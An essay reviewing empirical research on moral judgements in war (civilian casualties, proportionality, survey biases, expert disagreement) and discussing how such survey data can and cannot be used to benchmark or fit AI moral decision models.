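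People also disagree because they make different assumptions about someone they know nothing about. In 2016, 24 per cent of Americans would bomb the farmhouse if the second person was an innocent farmer, 78 per cent if he was an ISIS soldier, and 58.5 per cent if he was unidentified. When the researchers later asked 93 people about the unidentified person, those who would bomb put the chance that he belonged to ISIS at 71 per cent on average, compared with 46 per cent among those who would not. Those who would bomb may have chosen to because they thought he was an enemy, or they may have decided he was an enemy to justify the bombing.

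National differences are harder to establish. In 2022, only 32.5 per cent of British respondents said they would bomb the farmhouse with the unidentified person inside. Britons also scored lower than Americans on belief in total war, which Danielson and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. But only 43 Britons read that version, and when the researchers repeated the American study in 2020, 18 of 37 people, or 49 per cent, said they would bomb the farmhouse. By a rough calculation, the British result differs clearly from the 2016 American result but not from the 2020 one. The total war scores are a better comparison, because the researchers recruited both samples through the same website within six weeks of each other.

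Older Americans believed in total war slightly more than younger ones did. Men and women did not differ significantly in their willingness to bomb in the 2016 and 2020 studies. Danielson and colleagues did not ask about politics but expect it to matter, as it did among the hawkish and dovish legal experts who judged a targeted killing. Sagan and Valentino found that supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve of executing soldiers who had committed a massacre in a war of aggression, a difference that may be partly political.

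### What can an appeal to common opinion prove?

Philosophers often count it in a theory's favour if it matches what most people believe. Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025), in *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*, point out that philosophers of self-defence sometimes make opposite claims, without evidence, about what most people believe. Philosophers disagree, for example, about someone who kills an attacker whose gun turns out to be unloaded. Objectivists, including McMahan in his earlier work, say that the killing is wrong but excusable if the defender reasonably believed the gun was loaded. Subjectivists say that this reasonable belief can make the killing permissible.

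Olsen and colleagues put such cases to people in Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They left out Americans because the US has permissive gun laws and polarised views on self-defence. On a scale from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible), the average rating for killing a real threat was between 7.6 and 8.1 across three experiments. For killing someone whose gun was unloaded, it was between 7.3 and 7.5. People who saw both cases rated killing the person with the unloaded gun as slightly less permissible, but still well above the midpoint. The researchers also asked how blameworthy the defender was, so that people who wanted to excuse him could do so without calling the killing permissible.

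So the objectivists are wrong about common opinion, at least in these cases, though they could still be right about ethics. The result also shouldn't be extended to soldiers who reasonably but wrongly believe that their cause is just. The man with the unloaded gun has threatened murder and brought the danger on himself, while a soldier defending his country against an invasion has not. Olsen and colleagues suspect that people might judge differently if the apparent attacker were not at fault.

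It is often unclear which answer to a question about war should count as common opinion. A traditionalist can cite the majority who told Watkins and Goodwin that they accepted the equality of soldiers, while a revisionist can cite how people judged particular soldiers. Some philosophers trust judgements about cases more than abstract principles, but others think principles can correct judgements that loyalty or anger has distorted, and a survey cannot settle which view is right.

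Given the public's views, Sagan and Valentino fear that writing revisionist principles into the laws of war would reinforce intuitions that encourage the killing of civilians. This is a reasonable worry about how the public might misuse the theory, but it is not an objection to the theory itself, which does not permit soldiers with a just cause to massacre anyone.

Watkins's *The Morality of War* proposes a larger research programme on such judgements, combining just war theory with the experimental methods of moral psychology. Frankfurt and Coady (2021), in *Judgments of Morality in War*, object to basing it on just war theory and on the judgements of people living in peace. They also seem sceptical that laypeople's judgements inform public policy and the laws of war.

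The reliance on just war theory is the smaller problem. Researchers can take their questions from a theory and still get results that contradict it, and the results of the conjoint experiment did contradict the predictions drawn from revisionism. But researchers may still test only what philosophers already find interesting. Neither theory would have led them to ask what people assume about an unidentified man in a farmhouse, yet that assumption was closely linked to whether Americans would bomb him.

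The objection about peacetime is stronger. In *The Influence of War on Moral Judgments*, Watkins and Laham found that people are more willing to sacrifice one life for five in war than in peace, especially if that person belongs to the other side. In peacetime cases, people object much more to pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley towards someone, but in war the difference is smaller. Findings from peacetime scenarios therefore may not apply to war. War scenarios avoid this problem, but the people judging them may never have been near a war.

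There is a little evidence about people with military experience. Danielson and colleagues found some signs that respondents with military ties were more willing to bomb the unidentified person. Sagan and Valentino cite the philosopher Nancy Sherman's interviews with American veterans, many of whom worried about whether their war's cause was just and whether it outweighed the destruction. So linking a soldier's conduct to the war's cause is not just a mistake made by people who have never fought.

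Dill and Schubiger also describe a 2015 survey by Benbaji, Falk and Feldman in Israel, where much of the public has experience of war. Israelis' support for an attack depended on how the researchers described the victims. But the survey could not show whether respondents were reacting to the word "civilian", as traditionalists would, or to what the victims had done for the enemy. The second reaction would follow the revisionist principle that Americans largely ignored in the conjoint experiment.

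## Is the disagreement error, or a difference in values?

One officer in the Statman study might permit 30 civilian deaths in an attack on the general staff's headquarters and another might permit 200, and neither answer would have been unusual. One of them may have made a mistake, or might give a different number next week. They may be picturing different headquarters. They may agree about the facts but give different weight to foreign civilians. Or the question may have no exact answer, in which case both numbers are acceptable.

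Why people disagree matters to anyone fitting a moral model. Averaging many answers can cancel out random mistakes, and better information can clear up a misunderstanding, but neither will settle a disagreement between someone who puts civilians first and someone who puts soldiers first. The table shows what each explanation predicts and how to test it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
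|---|---|---|
| Unstable or biased judgement | The same person answers differently when the day, order or wording changes | Ask people twice, and vary irrelevant details at random |
| Different readings of the facts | People who assume the same facts mostly agree | Ask people what they assumed, then state the facts and ask again |
| Different values | Disagreement survives shared facts, and each person leans the same way in case after case | Fix the facts in numbers and compare a person's answers across scenarios |
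| No determinate answer | People agree about extreme cases, hesitate over the middle ones and tolerate other answers there | Ask for a range instead of a number, and ask whether someone who disagrees is mistaken |

Several explanations can be true of the same survey, or even of the same person. The military surveys described so far mostly asked each question once, which makes the explanations hard to separate. Some of the best evidence about instability in people's answers therefore comes from other dilemmas.

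### Unstable judgement

Philosophers have argued about runaway trolleys since the 1960s, so if expertise makes moral judgements stable, it should do so there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. Some pairs were versions of the trolley problem. Others compared harming with failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering one's own. Still others compared drunk driving that kills someone with drunk driving that happens to harm no one. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the other two groups.

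Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to eliminate the effect. They surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one case, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path or pulls a lever that drops a person there.

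People who read the switch case first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of the scale. Those who had just read about pushing or dropping someone gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. Order also changed whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When switching came first, 24 per cent rated pushing and switching equally, compared with 45 per cent when pushing came first. Order affected philosophers no less than other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the same change in order raised the share who rated their two cases equally from 26 to 56 per cent. That was a bigger shift than among other philosophers, though chance could explain the difference.

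Wording mattered even more. Some respondents read about a disease that threatened to kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read about a nuclear accident with the same structure. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the text described how many people would die, but only 32 per cent did when it described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

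Half of the respondents were told to reflect, to consider other versions of each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, but order and wording influenced them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases well, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

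These results show that bias can affect expert judgement, but not that it causes most disagreement. By a rough calculation from the published effect sizes, order accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings of the switch case, 2 per cent for dropping and less than 1 per cent for pushing. Reed and colleagues shuffled their six scenarios, so order may have added to the disagreement among their experts. But if order had no more influence there than in the switch case, most of the disagreement would have remained even with a fixed order.

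Reading the same wording can even make people agree more often. Going by the philosophers' figures, two philosophers who read the same version of the disease or nuclear scenario would make the same choice about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for two who read different versions. In a typical military survey, everyone reads the same version, so any bias in the wording pushes them all in the same direction. This makes the average verdict less trustworthy, but it cannot explain why two readers of the same text disagree.

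Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Someone who has just thought about pushing a hiker to his death may notice something troubling about the switch case that they would otherwise have missed. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option look better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario people read, but answers to that scenario were closer to an even split.

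The evidence that order changes people's principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the view that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the pushing case first. In the later study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction that chance could explain. The doctrine matters for the ethics of war because it supports the distinction between targeting civilians and foreseeing their deaths as a side effect.

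Another result from that study gives reason to be careful about inferring people's principles from their verdicts. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect after reading about pushing someone (60 per cent) than after reading about dropping someone (50 per cent). The doctrine treats the two cases alike, because both involve using a person's death to stop the boxcar. People may have disliked the physical push and then endorsed a principle that seemed to justify their reaction.

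Order experiments mostly compare groups, whereas repeating a question measures each person's consistency. In a 2024 study of who should receive a scarce kidney, Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Officers judging wars may be more or less consistent. But any two experts in the six-scenario survey gave different verdicts more than 60 per cent of the time, so inconsistency on this scale would explain only a small part of their disagreement.

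### The expertise defence

The "expertise defence" is the standard answer to experiments that find bias, given by philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the defence as arguing that nearly all such experiments until the early 2010s tested laypeople, and that critics had no right to assume trained philosophers would do equally badly. Tobia et al. point out that the defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning that irrelevant factors influence them less.

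Philosophers can judge differently from other people without being less biased. Tobia and two colleagues tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's summary, philosophers showed about as large a bias as other people, but in the opposite direction.

The philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. This is consistent with a modest version of the defence, in which training helps a little with some cases, but it does not justify treating one ethicist's verdict on a hard scenario as a reliable measurement.

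Defenders can also reply that philosophers are experts in argument, not in quick ratings. This has some support, since philosophers did unusually well on a test of simple mathematical problems whose obvious answers are wrong. But a moral model learns only from the verdicts, so if an ethicist's skill lies in the reasoning that follows a verdict, a rating on a five-point scale leaves out most of that skill.

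One study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite found that the wording of the disease scenario swayed intelligence analysts more than college students. Experience is most likely to improve judgement when people find out whether they were right. An officer may learn after a strike whether it destroyed the target and how many people died, which can improve the next forecast, but won't learn from the outcome whether 50 deaths were too many.

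### Different readings of the facts

People can disagree about a scenario because they understand it differently. They may also be answering different questions, like the raters in Reed and Jones who used their own definition of evil, or the later respondent who weighed experience and opinion as well as ethics. The surveys did not systematically ask people how they had understood the question, so it is unclear how common such answers were.

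An experiment for the Australian Army shows how much a decision to shoot can depend on what people think they see. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers in 2024 for the study, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided in each whether to shoot a stranger who appeared. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they knew that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

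In one set of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera, dressed in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the law of war and the rules of engagement.

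The labels made no significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. In the cabin clips, what the stranger was carrying made a very large difference. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, as their format suggests, the trainees decided correctly in about 93 per cent of the sharper rifle clips but only about 30 per cent of the sharper camera clips, which means they usually shot the person with the camera.

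The trainees had the same orders, so a likely explanation is that many mistook the camera for a weapon. But values could also have influenced them. Two gunners might see a dark object and each think there is a 40 per cent chance that it is a rifle. One may shoot to protect a colleague while the other waits to protect a possible civilian, because they disagree about which mistake would be worse. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask each gunner what they thought the person was holding and how sure they were.

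The result for the labels is uncertain. In the sharper cabin clips, the best estimate is that correct labels had no effect, but the margin of error allows a shift of about 10 percentage points either way when a decision was evenly balanced. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. Soldiers who had used an accurate system for months might respond differently.

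### Different values

The clearest evidence of a difference in values comes from cases where people see the same numbers and still choose differently. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) provides such a case, and also tests how easily advice can change people's choices. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

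At the end, the cadets faced a war dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, through three compromises, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Each option came with approximate casualties, and sacrificing all the civilians caused the fewest deaths overall. Before receiving any advice on the dilemma, 61 per cent of the cadets chose a compromise, and the rest split almost evenly between the extremes. Because the cadets had the casualty figures, their different choices are unlikely to reflect different forecasts of how many people would die.

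The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, mostly towards accepting more civilian deaths. When the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with exactly the answer they had started with.

Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 16 later returned to their original answer and 14 ended somewhere else. Only one cadet in the whole study ended up accepting more civilian deaths than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 finished further from the first recommendation than they began. Its effect on them therefore did not last, although *Robots in the moral loop* describes all 14 as showing a lasting change.

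The cadets seem to have fairly stable values that advice can temporarily override, but the study cannot confirm this. All of them received the recommendations in the same order, and none answered three times without advice, so some answers might have changed anyway. Cadets who returned to their first answer may also have done so partly because they remembered it. One explained a final choice by writing that it was their original answer.

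Their explanations point more clearly to a conflict of values. After the first recommendation, 49 per cent mentioned reducing total deaths and 33 per cent mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, 22 per cent mentioned total deaths and 57 per cent mentioned civilians. Many of those who resisted the first recommendation argued that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. Another cadet partly accepted the recommendation but refused to kill only civilians because it "would make me a monster". These people understood that more lives would be lost but thought something else mattered more.

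The robot was about as influential as the human adviser. Of the cadets it advised, 49 per cent changed their answer after the first recommendation, compared with 48 per cent of those with a human adviser. The groups were small, so the true difference could be about 25 percentage points either way. Several cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals, and one wrote that the robot "only sees the end goal".

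Machine advice therefore had a clear effect on the cadets but not on the Australian trainees. The tasks were so different that several explanations are possible. The trainees could check a label against what they saw, whereas the cadets had only their own views to check a moral recommendation against. The cadets had also worked with their adviser for months. In any case, a survey of people who have used a decision tool may partly measure the tool's values, which would be a problem for anyone calibrating the next version on their answers.

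The surveys of proportionality also suggest a difference in values. American officers named much higher limits than Israeli officers, and hawkish lawyers approved a targeted killing far more often than dovish ones. Random error alone would not produce these gaps, so members of each group must share something that explains them. Because that could be an assumption about the facts rather than a value, the surveys are weaker evidence than the cadets' choices.

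### Questions without an exact answer

Some of the remaining disagreement may be about cases that have no correct answer, because "excessive" is vague, like "tall". Nobody can say at what height a man becomes tall, and a single millimetre never seems to make the difference. Similarly, if 50 civilian deaths would not be excessive in an attack on the headquarters, it is hard to see how 51 could be. But repeating that step enough times would permit 50,000.

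Many philosophers think a vague word has clear cases at both ends and borderline cases in between, where people who understand the word may either apply it or not. Others, such as Timothy Williamson, think the word has a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. Neither view would help a commander decide whether 51 deaths are too many.

A separate problem is that civilian lives and military advantage have no shared unit. Two people who disagree about who is tall can still agree on each person's height in centimetres, but lives and military advantage can't be measured on one scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Suppose a planner cannot say whether destroying the headquarters is worth 100 deaths. If the two sides balanced exactly, saving one life would tip the decision, but most planners would be just as unsure about 99 deaths. They may be uncertain about the facts, or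 there may be no exact balance to find.

Some comparisons are still possible without an exchange rate. People can choose between two plans if one kills fewer civilians and achieves more, and they can reject a plan that would kill 1,000 civilians to destroy an empty truck.

In the Statman study, the academics who named a limit mostly agreed about very low and very high death tolls but not about those in between. Indeterminacy could explain this pattern, but so could a difference in values, if each academic had a precise limit in mind and those limits varied widely.

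Asking experts for both the most deaths that would clearly be acceptable and the fewest that would clearly be excessive would help to distinguish real disagreement from different answers within a shared grey area. Suppose, with invented figures, that one officer answers 30 and 300 and another answers 100 and 900. Both would regard 200 deaths as borderline, so they have little to disagree about in that case. A third officer who says that anything above 10 is clearly excessive really does disagree with them, because both would clearly accept 20. The Statman study asked for a single limit, so its answers cannot show how wide each expert's grey area was.

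### When equals disagree

Even if a question has a right answer, it is not obvious how confident people should be in theirs when equally qualified people disagree. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen and Adam Elga defend the conciliatory view, which holds that both friends should become much less confident because neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Elga would have each friend give the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

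Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view. He argues that what we should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on who disagrees with us. If only one of the two friends added correctly, she has better grounds for her answer, however sure the other feels.

On the conciliatory view, the officers who would permit 30 and 200 deaths should both doubt that their own limit is exactly right. They needn't both adopt 115, because averaging their limits gives them no new reason to think 115 is correct. They can stay confident that 5 deaths would be acceptable and 5,000 would not, because they agree about both. On Kelly's view, the officer who says 30 may be entitled to keep that limit, but only if the reasons support it, and each officer will think the reasons support their own limit.

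Friends who disagree about a restaurant bill can check it with a calculator. Sarah McGrath points out that we have no comparable way to check who is good at moral judgement. She argues that a controversial moral belief is not knowledge if we have no more reason to think that the people who reject it are wrong than to think that we are. This would apply to an officer's exact limit, but not to the belief that massacring prisoners is wrong, which few competent judges reject.

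Elga thinks that moral disputes often avoid this problem. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate, for example, also disagree about many related questions, so they rarely regard each other as equally good judges. The same might be true of hawks and doves. But this reasoning makes it easy to dismiss opponents by treating their disagreement as proof of poor judgement. It also doesn't apply to two officers with the same training who disagree about the number but agree about nearly everything else.

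Both views are about what to believe, but a commander also has to act. An officer who has lost confidence in a limit of 200 can look for a less harmful plan or ask for a review. If neither is possible, the officer will have to decide while still in doubt.

### From disagreement to virtue

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (*In Bello Proportionality*) draw a stronger conclusion from the proportionality survey. They argue that the wide disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to guide real decisions.

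That conclusion is reasonable for exact limits. If a commander asked one of the academics for a limit on deaths at the headquarters, the advice would depend largely on which academic the commander asked.

But commanders need other kinds of guidance too. Experts can explain which harms count, what to find out before deciding, and why a small air base justifies fewer deaths than a headquarters. They can also rule out extreme attacks. Similarly, doctors may disagree about when to operate on a bad back, but they can still usefully tell patients what the operation involves and which symptoms make it urgent.

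The inference also depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree because the questionnaire left out important facts, they might agree much more after reading a real intelligence file. If they hold different values, they can still show a commander what each view implies. Their advice would be worthless if their judgements were mostly noise, but the academics and officers generally allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, which would not happen if they had answered at random.

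De Wijze and his colleagues suggest looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do rather than from a rule or a calculation. A just and compassionate commander would presumably look hard for a less harmful plan, accept some risk to spare civilians, and never treat their deaths as mere numbers. Soldiers already think partly in these terms. The cadet who did not want to become a monster, for example, was worried about character as well as casualties.

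This approach suits a question with no exact answer, because two good commanders can make different choices. But that also means it won't settle the disagreement, since two brave and compassionate officers could still set limits of 30 and 200. If we call only the one who chose the right number virtuous, we already need to know the right number. If we rely on their wisdom, we face McGrath's problem again, because we have no independent way to tell who is wiser.

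Virtue ethics might still help if experts agree more about character than about numbers. Researchers could test this by showing experts detailed accounts of how several commanders reached their decisions and asking which commanders took enough care. If the experts largely agreed, they could offer useful guidance even though they could not agree on a limit.

### Can agreement show that a machine is ethical?

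LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to judging a machine's ethics by how well it matches people's answers to dilemmas. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data and a measure of how well a program performs on it. A benchmark for recognising apples contains right answers, because a picture either shows an apple or doesn't. For ethics, researchers have used people's opinions in place of right answers.

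LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected nearly 40 million data points. A program that matches this data has learned what the players tend to prefer. LaCroix argues that what they prefer is a fact about people, and becomes a moral fact only if we assume that whatever most people prefer is right.

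LaCroix adds that philosophers change the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, and then ask which feature made the difference. They did not design dilemmas to have right answers. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 paper on abortion because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys. On LaCroix's account, the conclusion of such an exercise is that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them, so someone with different intuitions has not given a wrong answer.

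This part of the argument goes too far. A question can be deliberately difficult and still have a right answer, as in a mathematics exam. LaCroix accepts that if we knew utilitarianism to be correct, we could use dilemmas to test machines. So the problem may only be that we don't agree on which answers are correct. That is still enough to support his main objection, because a survey of opinions does not establish which answers are correct.

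He also considers a reply from anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts. For them, matching human judgements is as close as a machine can come to being ethical. LaCroix grants this, but says that researchers often present their results as measurements of ethics when they have measured social acceptability. Anti-realists also have to say whose judgements count, and they cannot learn that from the survey.

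A more modest and more convincing reply is that disagreement with people can reveal a fault in a machine, even if agreement may not prove that the machine is ethical. If a program recommended bombing the refugees who knit socks for soldiers, we could reject the recommendation without a complete moral theory. Clear cases like this can serve as a minimum test, roughly as Reed and Jones proposed for their paradigm cases. The six scenarios can't serve as one because they divided the experts so much that a program could disagree with most of the experts without having made a mistake.

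A large majority can still be wrong. In the Australian clips, the standard came from the law of war and the rules of engagement, not from a vote. If the calculation from the published estimates is right, most of the trainees' decisions in the sharper clips of a person holding a camera were to shoot. A program trained to match those decisions would also shoot that person, and would score highly for agreeing with the trainees.

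## How can a model be fitted to people who disagree?

Even if a survey of opinions cannot establish which answers are right, a designer may still want a model that describes those opinions accurately. REV doesn't do this, because it turns every split among the experts into a single verdict. Other methods keep more of the disagreement, but they need more data or stronger assumptions. All of them learn from people's answers, so the designer must first decide whom to ask, and whether to ask about a person's act or a machine's.

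### A person, a machine or its programmers

Reed and colleagues asked respondents to imagine being a military decision-maker, so the answers describe what people want a human commander to do. Those answers are a suitable guide for a machine only if people hold machines to the same standard.

In three surveys reported in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017), people read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching might kill a child, while cancelling the strike might allow a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent said that the agent should launch, and they held the machines and the pilot to the same standard. But they blamed machines and humans differently for the same decision, apparently because they were less ready to see a machine as part of a social structure that could justify what it did.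 A model trained on judgements of blame could therefore treat machines and humans differently, even though a model trained on judgements of what the agent should do would not.

The 80 per cent figure covers only people who were comfortable judging the agent, and 49 per cent were not comfortable judging the drone. The share of all respondents who both accepted the question and favoured a launch may have been little more than 41 per cent. A data set of the remaining verdicts would show near consensus about what the drone should do and leave out the people who doubted that it could be judged.

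Some of those people may object to machines making such decisions at all. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a set of nine studies, found this aversion in military, medical, legal and driving decisions, even when the outcomes were good. Researchers can ask about this directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, included the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Someone who agrees may still think one of two attacks is worse, so a survey should record both answers.

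Markus Kneer, in *Seminar: Value Forks* (2025), calls it a "value fork" when we want a machine to follow different values than we would want a person to follow in the same situation. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report an example from Kneer and Viehoff (2025). When a resource was scarce, people more often wanted the decision-maker to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare if it was an AI than if it was a human. Kneer and Viehoff expect such differences to be rare in standard dilemmas where most people already favour saving the larger number. That may be why the drone surveys found no fork, and a fork may be more likely in scenarios that divide people almost evenly.

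Chen and Xie also tested whether it matters that someone programmed the machine. Their 1,002 American participants read about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Each participant judged one of four agents:

| Agent judged | Diverting is permissible | Agent should divert (or program the robot to) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
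| Robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval did not differ significantly between the repairman and the plain robot. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval, perhaps because programming a robot turns a desperate exception into a standing policy, or because the mention reminded people that someone had chosen to delegate the decision. The 13.4-point gap between the engineers and the plain robot is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7.8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman is borderline (P = 0.058).

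Even the smaller gap would matter in a close case. If 57 per cent of people wanted a commander to order an air strike, a drop of 7.8 points would leave just under half in favour of programming a machine to do so. A trolley experiment cannot show that the drop would be the same in war, but a designer can avoid the problem by asking people about the actual use. For a program that advises an officer, that means asking what the officer should do, and for an autonomous weapon, what the engineers may program it to do.

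People's answers can also depend on whether they are asked what is permissible or what should be done. In the mine experiment, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but should be done, and 43 said that it was permissible but should not be done. Together they are 13 per cent of the sample, so a model trained on judgements of permissibility would misreport a fair number of people's views about what should be done.

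### From the majority verdict to a probability

The usual way to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, is to have several people label each example and keep the most common label. This works well if the other labels are mistakes. For the six war scenarios, it would give the program six labels and discard more than half of the experts' answers.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues point out in *Jury Learning* (2022) that keeping every label does not solve the problem by itself. A program that gives only one answer per example reduces its error most by predicting the largest group's label. They cite work on detecting toxic online comments in which a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. On that scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

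A probabilistic choice model predicts how often people will choose an action instead of which action wins. Its usual form is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the weighted violation score of the other action minus that of A. If both actions violate the principles equally, d is 0 and the model predicts an even split. As A's violation shrinks relative to the other action's, d rises and P(A) approaches 1. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) applies this kind of model to data from the Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars. It credits the model to Luce and McFadden. It also trains a more flexible machine-learning model on the same data and compares the two, which can reveal considerations that the simple formula leaves out.

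Across the six war scenarios, roughly 47 per cent of the experts' answers favoured the more popular option, 35 per cent favoured the other, and 18 per cent were "neither". Of the answers that expressed a preference, about 57 per cent (47 / 82) were for the more popular option. Solving the formula for d gives ln(47 / 35), or about 0.29, which is only a weak tendency.

Leaving out the "neither" answers loses information, but a small extension to the model can keep them. Suppose each answer reflects a leaning that varies around d, and people answer "neither" when it falls within a band around zero. The split of 47 : 35 : 18 then implies a d of about 0.25 and a band from −0.37 to 0.37. More cut-off points could separate "clearly" from "somewhat" preferable.

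The size of the weights matters in the choice model, unlike in REV. In the border scenario, REV's weights of 1.00 for civilians and 0.25 for proportionality would give a d of 0.75 and predict that 68 per cent of people with a preference choose the air strike. Doubling every weight would leave REV's recommendation unchanged but raise the predicted share to 82 per cent. A survey can show which prediction is closer to the actual share.

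### Unsure judges or firm camps

A prediction of 57 per cent for action A could describe two different groups. In one, every judge is unsure and has a 57 per cent chance of choosing A on any given day. In the other, 57 per cent of judges always choose A and the rest always choose B. If each judge answers only once, both groups produce the same totals, and collecting more single answers can't distinguish them. The table shows what happens if 1,000 judges answer twice, either on separate occasions or about two equivalent scenarios.

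| | A both times | A once, B once | B both times | Share choosing A each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure judges | 325 | 490 | 185 | 57% |
| Two firm camps | 570 | 0 | 430 | 57% |

Real people will usually fall somewhere between firm camps and unsure judges. The unsure judges in the table change their answers 49 per cent of the time. Participants in the kidney study changed theirs at most about 18 per cent of the time, so they behaved more like firm camps, although some may have repeated answers they remembered.

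Each respondent to the war survey saw six scenarios, so the existing answers allow a rough test of whether the experts hold opposing views or are unsure. An expert who firmly ranks the four principles cannot put civilians above necessity, necessity above proportionality, and proportionality above civilians. If 57 per cent of the experts ranked the principles in REV's order and 43 per cent in the exact reverse, every scenario would split 57 : 43 and every expert's answers would fit a ranking. If the same split arose because every expert was unsure, only about 39 per cent would give answers that fit a ranking, and they would do so by chance.

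The full test needs experts who never answered "neither". If those answers were spread at random, about 26 of the 86 experts would qualify. We would expect all 26 to be consistent if they belonged to firm camps, but only about 10 if they were unsure. The published averages can't show which is true, but the individual answers might. A firm judge could still look inconsistent by disagreeing with the researchers about which principle an option violates.

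If people's answers fall into two firm camps, a weight halfway between them matches nobody's view, and the designer has to decide how to treat a large minority that will reject the result.

### Estimating each person's weights

To tell such groups apart, a model can give each person their own weights. These weights are hard to estimate because most people answer only a few questions. A respondent who puts civilians first in all three relevant scenarios may always do so, or may only tend to.

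Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with this by assuming that each person's weights come from a group distribution. The model has three levels:

1. The group has an average weight for every feature, and a measure of how much its members differ.
2. Each member's weights are a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution around those averages.
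3. Each of the member's choices follows the probability formula above, using that member's weights.

The program uses the choices to estimate the weights of the group and its members together. When a person has given few answers, the estimate for that person depends mostly on the group, and as the answers accumulate, it depends more on the person. In a simplified example with invented figures, the group chooses to protect civilians 57 per cent of the time, and one member does so in four scenarios out of four. That member's answers alone would give an estimate of 100 per cent. If the group's average counts for as much as four answers, the estimate is (4 + 0.57 × 4) / 8, or about 79 per cent. If the members differ so much that the average counts for only one answer, the estimate rises to about 91 per cent.

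The distribution also describes which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, so evidence about one weight helps to estimate the other. In war, someone who gives a lot of weight to the deaths of foreign civilians might also care more about captured enemy soldiers, but researchers would have to check this.

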